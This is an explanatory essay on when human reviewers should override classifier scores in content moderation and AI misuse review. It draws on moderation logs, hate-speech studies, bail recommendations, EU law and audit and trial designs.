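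An approval can follow a removal even when nobody made a mistake. One subreddit's bot posted a notice that moderators were filtering all comments by default, so later human approvals were part of the normal process. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. When they restore a thread, they may reverse many removals without judging each comment.

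Human moderators also reverse each other. In 11,587 such reversals, the second moderator was on average 51 days more senior than the first. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It may also mean that senior moderators make the final decision whether or not they are right. And 51 days is not much extra experience.

If moderators don't reverse a removal, that is also weak evidence that the filter was right. In subreddits about politics, filters removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" for containing the word "idiot", and moderators rarely restored them.

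The researchers also measured how well a trained model could predict the final decision from the comment's text alone. Cases where humans corrected bots were easier to predict than undisputed human decisions, while disputes between humans were harder. Six language models showed a similar pattern. The best of them, Meta's Llama 70B, scored an F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot, and 0.51 on disputes between humans, which is hardly better than guessing.

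A better classifier could therefore probably have made most of the moderators' corrections unnecessary. Alipour and colleagues suspect that better models may not be enough for disputes between humans, because these cases are inherently difficult. That conclusion seems too strong, since the language models received the comment and the subreddit's description and rules, but not the thread. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and the rest of a conversation often shows whether someone is trolling.

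The logs are good evidence that volunteers often reverse the decisions of crude filters. Because nobody independently judged the comments again, the logs are only weak evidence that letting volunteers override filters freely makes moderation more accurate.

### Sending the highest-scored posts to reviewers

Researchers have collected a large set of independent judgments on hate speech, but there is no record of what moderators decided. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew samples from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets. Averaged over eight languages, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy, meaning they attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, or encouraged violence against it.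 Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

Classifiers were bad at deciding which tweets were hateful but fairly good at ranking them by how likely they were to be hateful. No threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also catching many that weren't. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, had the same problem. But about half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier for their language scored highest.

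Even near the top of that ranking, hateful tweets are rare. If half of the 0.29% fall within the top 3.2%, only about 45 of every 1,000 tweets in that group are hateful. If the system recommended removing all of them, reviewers would have to override more than 95% of its recommendations. A score like this can help decide what reviewers read first, but they shouldn't use it as a starting point for the decision itself.

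Many of the classifiers' errors involve a distinction that people might be able to draw. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful. The policy allowed these tweets because they contained insults or swearing but did not target a protected group. They make up more than 38% of the false positives, since the top-scored tweets also include hateful ones. Other false positives quoted hateful language without endorsing it, or depended on context or unusual spelling.

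Trained annotators agreed only moderately when they sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Agreement was higher, at 0.65, when two annotators decided whether a hateful tweet was also violent. The annotators saw only the text of each tweet, so the results do not show how well a moderator would recognise a mere insult with a score of 0.95 displayed beside it.

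Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue. They ranked tweets by classifier score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes) combined, and assumed that three moderators would read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. With the staff Twitter reported, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would have required about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. For English alone, the cost would have been 1.3%.

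The simulation cannot show whether reviewers make good decisions, because the researchers assumed that moderators would remove every hateful tweet they read. They also did not count wrongful removals. As a result, using one reviewer per tweet instead of three cuts the cost from 7.9% of revenue to 2.6% with no loss of quality in the simulation, although in practice the second and third reviewers are there to catch the first one's mistakes.

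With realistic error rates, moderators would wrongly remove many tweets. Suppose they read 1,000 tweets from the top 3.2%, of which 45 are hateful. If they catch 80% of the hateful tweets and wrongly remove 5% of the others, they remove 36 hateful tweets and 48 that the policy allows. More than half their removals are mistakes, even though they judge 94% of the tweets correctly. Twitter could avoid some of these mistakes by removing a tweet only when at least two of the three reviewers agree to remove it, provided the reviewers don't all make the same errors.

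### A classifier's advice on sensitive documents

Two other studies compared reviewers who could see a machine's output with reviewers who could not. The older one, from 2020, concerned government documents. Before British officials release records to a public archive, someone has to find any information that the law exempts from release, such as personal details or remarks that could damage relations with another country. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis gave this task to eight people who had studied or worked in politics or international relations but were not expert reviewers.

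Each participant read three batches of 20 documents, each with five sensitive documents. One batch came without predictions, one with predictions from a simulated classifier that made five errors, and one with predictions that were always right. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sensitive documents identified and the share of other documents cleared. Guessing gives 0.50.

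| | No predictions | Classifier with balanced accuracy of 0.70 | Classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents identified | 33% | 58% | 85% |
| Other documents cleared | 68% | 80% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words read per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

The imperfect classifier made people much faster and more accurate. On its own, however, it would have identified 60% of the sensitive documents and cleared 80% of the others, almost exactly the same rates as people achieved when using it. Either they mostly followed it, or they corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

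Participants overrode about four of the 20 predictions from the classifier that was always right, even though they had to write a short comment on each decision and highlight the text in any document they considered sensitive. The students in Tao and colleagues' trial became more discerning when they had to write reasons, but a similar requirement did not prevent bad overrides here. However, "always right" meant agreeing with one expert, and experts agreed with each other only moderately in earlier tests, so some of these overrides may have been defensible.

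The screen also showed the classifier's confidence. Participants tended to agree with the classifier more when its confidence was higher, but no two confidence levels differed significantly in the statistical sense. This is weak evidence of how reviewers respond to a calibrated score. McDonald and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, so paying attention to them would not have helped participants, and eight participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

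Participants read about 95 words per minute faster when they agreed with the classifier than when they disagreed. This may be because they agreed more often on easy documents. But if disagreeing itself takes longer, a moderator with an hourly quota of posts has a reason to accept the score.

### One reviewer, with and without the machine's findings

The more recent study is about advertising, not harmful content. Anoki, a company that generates video advertisements with AI, also uses AI models to look for faults in them, such as a garbled label or a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. Human reviewers accept or reject each finding and add any faults the models missed. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, report what happened when the company hid the findings. (They are a different team from Agarwal and colleagues, who studied radiologists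 and fact-checkers.)

Reviewers checked 60 advertisements with the findings visible, and in 58% of scenes a majority of them marked the product as wrong. Two people later reviewed the same advertisements without the findings and marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of them had also taken part in the first round two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

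The researchers planned the comparison for each reviewer in advance but decided to average the two only after seeing the data. A single person's results are also a weak basis for a general estimate. That person always did the round with findings first, so boredom with advertisements they had already reviewed may explain part of the drop. In the round without findings, they marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20, and their median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. Their marks on the same advertisements did not decline this way in the round with findings. A tired reviewer may have stayed more alert with the findings available, or may have just accepted them.

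Haste does not seem to fully explain this. In an exploratory analysis, reviewers who worked without the findings for at least 4.1 minutes, the median review time with findings, still marked only 35% of scenes. When the findings were visible, the majority marked 65% of scenes in the same advertisements.

Nobody knows how many of the extra marks were correct, because the company had no independent judgments of these advertisements. On a separate set of scenes, which people labelled without seeing the model's output, 46% of the model's findings about products were correct, while reviewers in the main round accepted 75% of such findings. Automation bias may explain some of this gap, but the main round probably also contained more faults, since the model flagged 70% of the scenes in that round and 47% in the other set. Reviewers did, however, reject 153 of 187 findings about pronunciation. The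 software may have encouraged them to agree, because a thumbs-up copied the finding into the reviewer's answer.

Agarwaal and colleagues note that reviewers often miss a fault but agree on it once someone points it out. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 90% of the product faults the model had missed were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of those it had flagged. But people who see the same suggestion may agree because of it. Two moderators who have both seen a score of 0.95 are therefore not judging independently, and their agreement cannot replace an audit sample.

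Reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of these the model had found nothing wrong with it. A company that asked reviewers only to confirm or reject the model's findings would have lost those corrections.

### What appeal figures can and cannot show

Platforms can also count how many of their automated removals they reverse on appeal. This is not a reliable estimate of the classifier's error rate, because users don't choose at random which removals to appeal.

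Suppose a system removes 10,000 posts and 500 of the removals (5%) are mistakes. If 20% of the users with wrongly removed posts appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 290 appeals. If staff decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 100 removals, which is 34% of appeals and 1% of all removals. Even then, neither percentage is close to the true error rate of 5%.

The figures can also change when the classifier does not. If the platform adds a simple appeal button, perhaps 40% of users whose posts were wrongly removed and 10% of the others will appeal. The share of appeals that succeed then falls from 34% to 17%, while the share of removals reversed doubles from 1% to 2%. The platform could present this change as either an improvement or a deterioration.

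A successful appeal may also depend on information the first reviewer could not have known. The user might explain a joke, or prove that she owns the network she asked an AI model to attack. Such a reversal doesn't show that the original decision was careless. The figures also leave out most false negatives, since appeals mainly concern removed posts.

Comparing automated decisions with human ones is especially misleading if the platform uses two thresholds, because people then decide only the uncertain cases. Reviewers will probably make more mistakes and have more decisions overturned on appeal, even if they would have been more accurate than the system on every type of post. A fair comparison would have to use posts with similar scores and have auditors judge both removals and posts that stayed up.

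### The Tumbler Ridge account

Appeals are even less useful in misuse review at AI companies, where the most serious mistake may be failing to warn someone outside the company. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection identified an account, and staff debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but judged that the case did not show the imminent and credible risk it required for a referral. The user is suspected of carrying out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

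The detection system identified the account and the company acted on it, so the publicly known facts do not describe an override of a classifier score. The disagreement was about whether the case also met the threshold for telling the police. A company may ban an account because its user has broken the rules, but telling the police requires a judgment about what that person might do outside the product. The two decisions have different consequences, and a case can easily meet the threshold for a ban without meeting the one for a police report.

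If the suspicion is correct, the attack took place about eight months after the company reviewed the account. A test that requires imminent danger will exclude many threats that are eight months away, so the staff may have applied it correctly and still reached a decision that looks wrong in hindsight. In that case, the remedy would be a different test rather than more freedom for reviewers to override the score.

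Whether the test should be broader depends on how many similar accounts there are. In an invented example, a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and the owners of five of them later attack someone. A strict rule refers 50 accounts to the police, including one of the five. A broader rule refers 1,000, including four of the five. The broader rule therefore refers three more future attackers and 947 more people who would never have attacked anyone. It is better only if missing an attacker is at least 316 times as bad as a needless referral.

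Many people would accept that ratio when lives are at stake, but a referral does not guarantee that the police will prevent an attack. If they prevent one in three of the attacks they are warned about, the company has to make about 950 additional referrals to prevent one attack. Some of those referrals will lead police to visit novelists, or teenagers who were describing a fantasy. Users in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect a police visit. Nobody can weigh these harms properly without the real numbers, which cannot be determined from the killings in Tumbler Ridge.

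The case therefore cannot show whether free override is better than a stated-reason rule. Under free override, a worried reviewer might have called the police, and a less worried colleague might have closed the file. Under a stated-reason rule, the result would have depended on which reasons the company accepted. To compare the two, someone would need to follow many similar accounts under each, including all the accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, which rarely make the news.

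A company that changes its practice after such a case also risks overreacting, as some bail judges seem to have done after a shocking crime. A single case can reveal a flaw in a rule, such as a requirement that threats be imminent, which excludes slow preparation, but it cannot show how far to lower the threshold.

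## Writing the override rule and checking that it works

Most of a stated-reason rule can go into the form that reviewers fill in when they disagree with the classifier. The rule has five parts:

1. Show reviewers a list of what the classifier processes and what it leaves out, such as the thread or today's news. Knowing an algorithm's inputs reduced people's errors in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments.
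2. Make the classifier's decision the default. Once the reviewer has read the case, that decision takes effect unless she changes it.
3. If she wants to change it, ask which fact the classifier lacked, where she found it, and whether it makes harm more or less likely.
4. Ask the same questions about upward and downward overrides. Allegheny County's approval rule covered only one direction.
5. Send disagreements about the threshold to whoever sets it.

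Here is how two reviewers might fill in the form for the Minecraft post, which scored 0.86:

| Question | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the classifier lack? | The users are playing Minecraft, and the "house" is a building in the game | The account is four years old with no violations, and he is obviously joking |
| Where did you find it? | Two earlier messages in the thread (linked) | The user's profile |
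| Which way does it point, and why? | Towards leaving the post up, because players often threaten each other's buildings | Towards leaving the post up |

Both reviewers reach the same decision, and it is probably right. But the second reviewer cites only the account's age and record, which the classifier already used, so she is counting them twice. "Obviously joking" is a conclusion that nobody can check without knowing what led her to it.

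A reviewer sometimes needs to correct an error without having any new information, as when the Reddit filter removed a comment for containing "entrenched". The form should let her give a misreading as the reason for an override if she quotes the words and explains how the classifier seems to have misread them. Otherwise, the rule would require her to let an obvious error stand.

A reviewer's belief that the company removes too many posts is not a fact about the post she is reviewing, so the decision stands. She can press a separate button to send her complaint to the policy team. If 60 complaints in a month concern song lyrics that scored between 0.80 and 0.85, the policy team can make one decision that covers all of them. Someone on each shift needs the authority to decide urgent disputes, such as one about a threat that gives the victim's address.

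### Stock phrases and invented reasons

Requiring a reason for each override can achieve little. In June 2011, a Kentucky law made release without money bail the recommended decision for defendants whose risk level was low or moderate. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a few words to a court officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The risk level already included the risk of missing a court date, so those words added no new information.

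Before the law, judges required no money from about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, so judges still overrode more than half of the recommendations. The share of these defendants released from jail rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016 and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores.

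When overriding is easy, reviewers can also treat groups differently. The Intercept describes a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. The abstract of the 2025 version doesn't mention this result. A platform could look for a similar pattern by comparing override rates across languages or dialects for posts with the same score.

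The form can make stock phrases harder to use by requiring a link to the evidence, such as the message in the thread or the email from the network's owner. A menu makes reasons easier to count, but tired reviewers may pick the first item, so the form should also include a field for the specific fact.

A moderator can give a specific, true reason that played no part in the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Moderators could likewise pick facts from a thread to justify a decision they had already made.

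An organisation can detect some invented reasons for overrides by checking how often the fact a reviewer cites also appears in cases where she followed the score. Suppose a moderator clears 50 flagged posts, and for 40 of them she gives the reason that the two users know each other. If the users also know each other in 80% of the flagged posts she removes, that fact can't explain why she clears some and removes others.

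### When reviewers stop overriding

A rule that is too demanding can stop reviewers from using what they know, because they may want to save time or fear blame for wrongly rejecting a recommendation. Albright's study suggests that blame matters, because Kentucky's law changed judges' decisions without changing the predictions they received.

The court officer gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points and told the judge only the resulting risk level. A defendant with 13 points counted as moderate risk and one with 14 as high risk, although they were almost equally risky. Albright compared judges' leniency on either side of that cutoff. Defendants just below the cutoff were more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. The gap grew by 6.2 percentage points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants with 14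 points avoided money bail.

The new recommendation may not explain all of that increase. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label's effect there grew only slightly after the law, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

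Albright also examined people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the label, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the state's recommendation takes less of the blame if it ends badly, because "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (quoted in McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). The results count against the idea that recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction. But they would also fit judges who simply deferred to the legislature without worrying about blame. The results also don't show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

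If agreeing with a recommendation protects a judge, rejecting one may expose her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra personal cost when she departs from a recommendation and is wrong. Call that cost Δ. In a moderation queue, the organisation wants a reviewer to leave a flagged post up if, after considering everything she knows, she thinks the probability of harm is below c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). The reviewer instead applies the cut-off

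c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN + Δ)

At the company with a threshold of 0.80, a wrongful removal does four units of harm and a missed violation does one. Suppose a reviewer who clears a flagged post faces an unpleasant meeting if it proves harmful, and she dreads this as much as five more units of harm. Her cut-off falls to 4/(4 + 1 + 5), or 0.40. If a thread lowers the probability that the post is harmful from 0.86 to 0.60, she will still remove it, even though removing it causes 1.6 units of expected harm and leaving it up causes only 0.6.

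McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such a penalty makes people follow recommendations more often and never improves their decisions. In one of their examples, the person and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. If both types of error are equally harmful, the person alone is wrong 25% of the time, and a simple recommendation reduces this to 12.5%. If fear of blame makes her play safe whenever that is the recommendation, she is wrong 18.75% of the time, so half the benefit disappears. In some other settings, any recommendation would be worse than none.

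McLaughlin and Spiess propose recommending the safe action less often when people are afraid to reject it, and making no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. A platform could show reviewers posts that score between 0.70 and 0.90 without a default decision, and ask for a brief reason whichever way they decide. Reviewers would then have no recommendation to defy in the cases where their own knowledge is most likely to matter.

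The company can also reduce the blame for overrides that turn out badly. At a threshold of 0.80, a reviewer is right to leave up a post with a 60% chance of being harmful, even though six out of ten such posts will be harmful. If her manager reprimands her for each harmful one, she will learn to stop overriding. It is fairer to judge a batch of overrides against the break-even rate, and to treat wrongly accepting a score as seriously as wrongly rejecting one.

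The form could ask the reviewer for a reason in a random tenth of the cases where she follows the score, so that agreeing is not the quickest way through the queue. The request should appear only after she has decided. If she agrees with the score in 950 of 1,000 cases and each reason takes 20 seconds, this adds about half an hour of work.

### Whether oversight makes a bad classifier look safe

An override form could do harm if it persuaded people to accept a classifier that nobody should use. Green argues that human oversight policies have this effect with government algorithms. The policies reassure the public without fixing the algorithm, and they shift blame for its mistakes from the officials who adopted it to the staff who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators,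 although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green finds similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to change any.

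He would instead put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval.

One reply is that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well. Green concluded in 2022 that the vast majority of research suggested otherwise, but he noted that Allegheny County's staff had caught many faulty scores. The Colorado trial has since provided some evidence that teams make better decisions with a score when they know things the score leaves out. Green's proposal also depends on evidence about how people use an algorithm, which a log of audited overrides would provide. He lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the measures researchers should evaluate.

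That reply works only if errors recorded in the log can lead the company to withdraw the classifier. If auditors find that 40% of the removals it recommends in one language are mistakes, asking reviewers in that language to be more careful is a poor response. The company should decide in advance how many such errors it will tolerate before switching off the classifier, and show the figures to someone outside the team that built it. A company that keeps the log to itself and mentions human review whenever users complain is doing what Green warns against.

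### What European law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular situation. These duties have not started yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and police assessments of reoffending risk, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Content moderation is not on the list, so Article 14 will not cover most platforms' classifiers.

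Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects, already applies. A permanent ban from an important service might have such effects. Where the article allows a solely automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, they can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

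Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users challenge moderation decisions. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not decide them solely by automated means. The article probably doesn't cover banning a user over private conversations with a chatbot, because it applies to services that spread users' content to the public.

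A strict stated-reason rule could conflict with each of these laws, but small changes should fix that:

- A reviewer who can override only by naming a fact the classifier lacked cannot override "in any particular situation", as Article 14 requires. The option to report a misreading helps, and for everything else she needs quick access to someone who can reverse the decision.
- If the default takes effect before anyone has read the case, the decision is automated in substance. For decisions with serious effects, the reviewer should have to open the case, consider the evidence and confirm the result, even if she doesn't have to explain her agreement. After the SCHUFA ruling, it is uncertain whether that is enough when reviewers nearly always follow the score.
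- A complaint needs a fresh look. The Digital Services Act also requires the platform to send the user a reasoned decision, so the person handling the complaint should give reasons for upholding a removal as well as for reversing it.

Some guidance treats reviewers almost always agreeing with a classifier as a sign that the decision is really automated. A company should not respond by setting a quota for overrides. If a classifier is right in 980 of 1,000 cases and reviewers have to override 100 of them, at least 80 of those overrides will be wrong. Records of what reviewers opened and how many known errors they catch are better evidence that they are exercising judgment than the number of overrides.

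Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Green cites research showing that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to check the system's output. A company could therefore comply with that part of Article 14 while its reviewers still miss most of the classifier's errors, and only an audit would reveal this.

### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

An audit should draw random samples from the cases where reviewers followed the score and from those where they overrode it. Suppose a team makes 10,000 decisions and the auditors judge 200 of each kind:

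| Reviewer's decision | Total | Audited | Found to be wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the score | 9,500 | 200 | 8 | 380 |
| Overrode the score | 500 | 200 | 80 | 200 |

The team made about 580 wrong decisions, so it was right 94.2% of the time. The classifier alone would have made 680 errors (the 380 that reviewers accepted and the 300 that they corrected), so it would have been right 93.2% of the time. The reviewers caught 44% of the classifier's errors.

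Suppose the company audits only the overrides and assumes that the other decisions were right. It finds the same 300 corrections and 200 mistakes, so it correctly concludes that overriding produced 100 more right decisions. But it also concludes that the classifier is right 97% of the time, that the team is right 98% of the time, and that reviewers catch every error the classifier makes. This audit can't detect automation bias because it excludes the cases where a reviewer accepted a wrong score.

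Developers face the same problem when they correct the labels they use to test a classifier. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates this problem with human labellers who are each right 80% of the time. Checking only the cases where the labels and the classifier disagree makes the classifier look better than it is, because the errors it shares with the labellers are never checked. Leaving the labels uncorrected makes it look worse than it is, because some of its correct answers count as mistakes.

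The estimate of 380 accepted errors is rough. With 8 errors in a sample of 200, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 190 to 730. A company that worries most about missed threats should audit more of its agreements, especially decisions to leave up posts that scored just below the threshold. It should also audit posts that the system handled without a reviewer.

Auditors should see the evidence that the reviewer had, such as the thread or the network owner's email, but not the score, the decision or her argument. Once they have recorded their own decision, they can read her reason and check whether the fact she cited was true. For banned accounts, they can judge only whether the evidence justified the ban, because of the selective labels problem.

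The company should assign cases to reviewers at random within each language and queue. Otherwise a reviewer who gets the hardest posts will look worse than a colleague who gets easy ones. The company can then count right and wrong overrides by reviewer, reason and direction. Suppose one reviewer's downward overrides are right in 54 of 60 cases when her reason is that the thread shows a game, and in 14 of 40 when her reason is that the target is a friend. Her overall rate of 68% doesn't show this difference. If the break-even rate is 50%, she should keep overriding for the first reason and stop overriding for the second unless she has better evidence of friendship.

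### How many overrides to judge

It takes many cases to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose the break-even rate is 50%, and the company wants to recognise a reviewer whose overrides are right 60% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when the reviewer's true rate is 50%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6, the number of overrides it needs is

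n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194. A reviewer would need to be right in about 111 of the 194 for the result to be significant.

Smaller differences take far more overrides to detect, about 780 to tell a reviewer who is right 55% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. The number also depends on the break-even rate. At the company with a threshold of 0.80, downward overrides need to be right only 20% of the time, and it would take about 137 of them to recognise a reviewer who is right 30% of the time.

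Auditors' mistakes increase the number of overrides needed. If each of three auditors is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A reviewer whose overrides are right 60% of the time will appear to be right 58% of the time, while a reviewer who is right 50% of the time will still appear to be right 50% of the time. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 305 overrides instead of 194.

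A moderator who overrides 5% of scores must review about 3,900 posts to produce 194 overrides, which may take a month. A misuse team that examines 50 accounts a day and overrides 10% of the scores reaches that number in about eight weeks. If five people share the work equally, each needs about nine months to produce 194 overrides of their own. Such a team should start by testing everyone's overrides together, or by testing its most common reasons for overriding.

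A large team has the opposite problem, because if 30 reviewers all have a true rate of exactly 50%, one or two will still produce a significant result by chance. Before giving or withdrawing a reviewer's right to override, the company should check that reviewer's result against a second batch of cases, much as Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's earlier and later decisions.

### Trialling two rules side by side

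The best way to choose between free override and a stated-reason rule is to try both at once. The company should randomly assign reviewers, rather than posts, to the two rules. A moderator who has to give reasons for every second post will probably start looking for reasons in the others too, which would make the rule's effect seem smaller. Raji and Liu raised the same concern about the trial in Dane County.

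Reviewers' behaviour also changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose a design in which some people have the assistance throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. It was meant for comparing decisions with and without an algorithm, but it would suit a comparison of two override rules. With 40 reviewers, the schedule might look like this:

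| Reviewers | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Free override | Free override | Free override |
| 10 | Stated reason | Stated reason | Stated reason |
| 5 | Free override | Stated reason | Stated reason |
| 5 | Free override | Free override | Stated reason |
| 5 | Stated reason | Free override | Free override |
| 5 | Stated reason | Stated reason | Free override |

Suppose that in weeks 9–12 the reviewers who have always had free override are right in 93% of their decisions, those who have just started giving reasons in 95%, and those who have given reasons throughout in 94%. The rule then raises accuracy by 2 percentage points at first, but 1 point disappears as reviewers get used to it, perhaps because they have found phrases that the form accepts. A four-week pilot would have overstated the benefit. The five reviewers who have just gone back to free override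 show whether people keep looking for a specific fact without the form.

A company interested only in the overall effect can put half its reviewers under each rule for the whole trial, which Wang and Baiocchi note can be more efficient. In either design, the number of reviewers matters more than the number of posts. If auditors judge 100 decisions by each of 40 reviewers, and 2% of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between reviewers, the 4,000 decisions provide only about as much information as 1,340 independent ones.

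The trial should compare the harm from all final decisions, because the success rate of overrides can be misleading. Suppose that under free override, reviewers override 100 of 1,000 scores and are right 60 times, for a net gain of 20 correct decisions. Under the stricter rule, they override only 20 and are right 16 times. Their success rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the net gain falls to 12. The company should also record how long each decision takes, since reviewers who spend less time on forms can read more posts.

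### When a recurring reason should become an input

If reviewers keep overriding the classifier for the same reason and auditors keep agreeing, the company should consider giving the classifier the information the reviewers relied on. Suppose reviewers clear 300 posts a month because the thread shows that the users are playing a game, and 90% of those overrides are right. If the system also removes 100,000 high-scoring posts a month without review, and 1% of them are jokes between players, it wrongly removes another 1,000 posts. A classifier that processed threads could prevent many of those mistakes too.

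Software has to be able to process the fact, and the fact should be hard to fake. A thread usually meets both conditions. A user's unverified claim that a network's owner hired him doesn't, but a record that staff confirmed the claim with the owner would.

Before switching, the company can run the new version alongside the old one, without acting on its scores, and compare the two on a random audit sample. Testing only on past overrides would favour the new version, since those are the cases in which reviewers rejected the old version's decisions. The company should then check the new scores' calibration and repeat the matched-pair test.

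It also has to update the list of inputs that reviewers see and stop accepting "the thread is a game" as a reason by itself. Rare or very recent facts should stay on the form, because developers might need weeks to collect examples and retrain the classifier.
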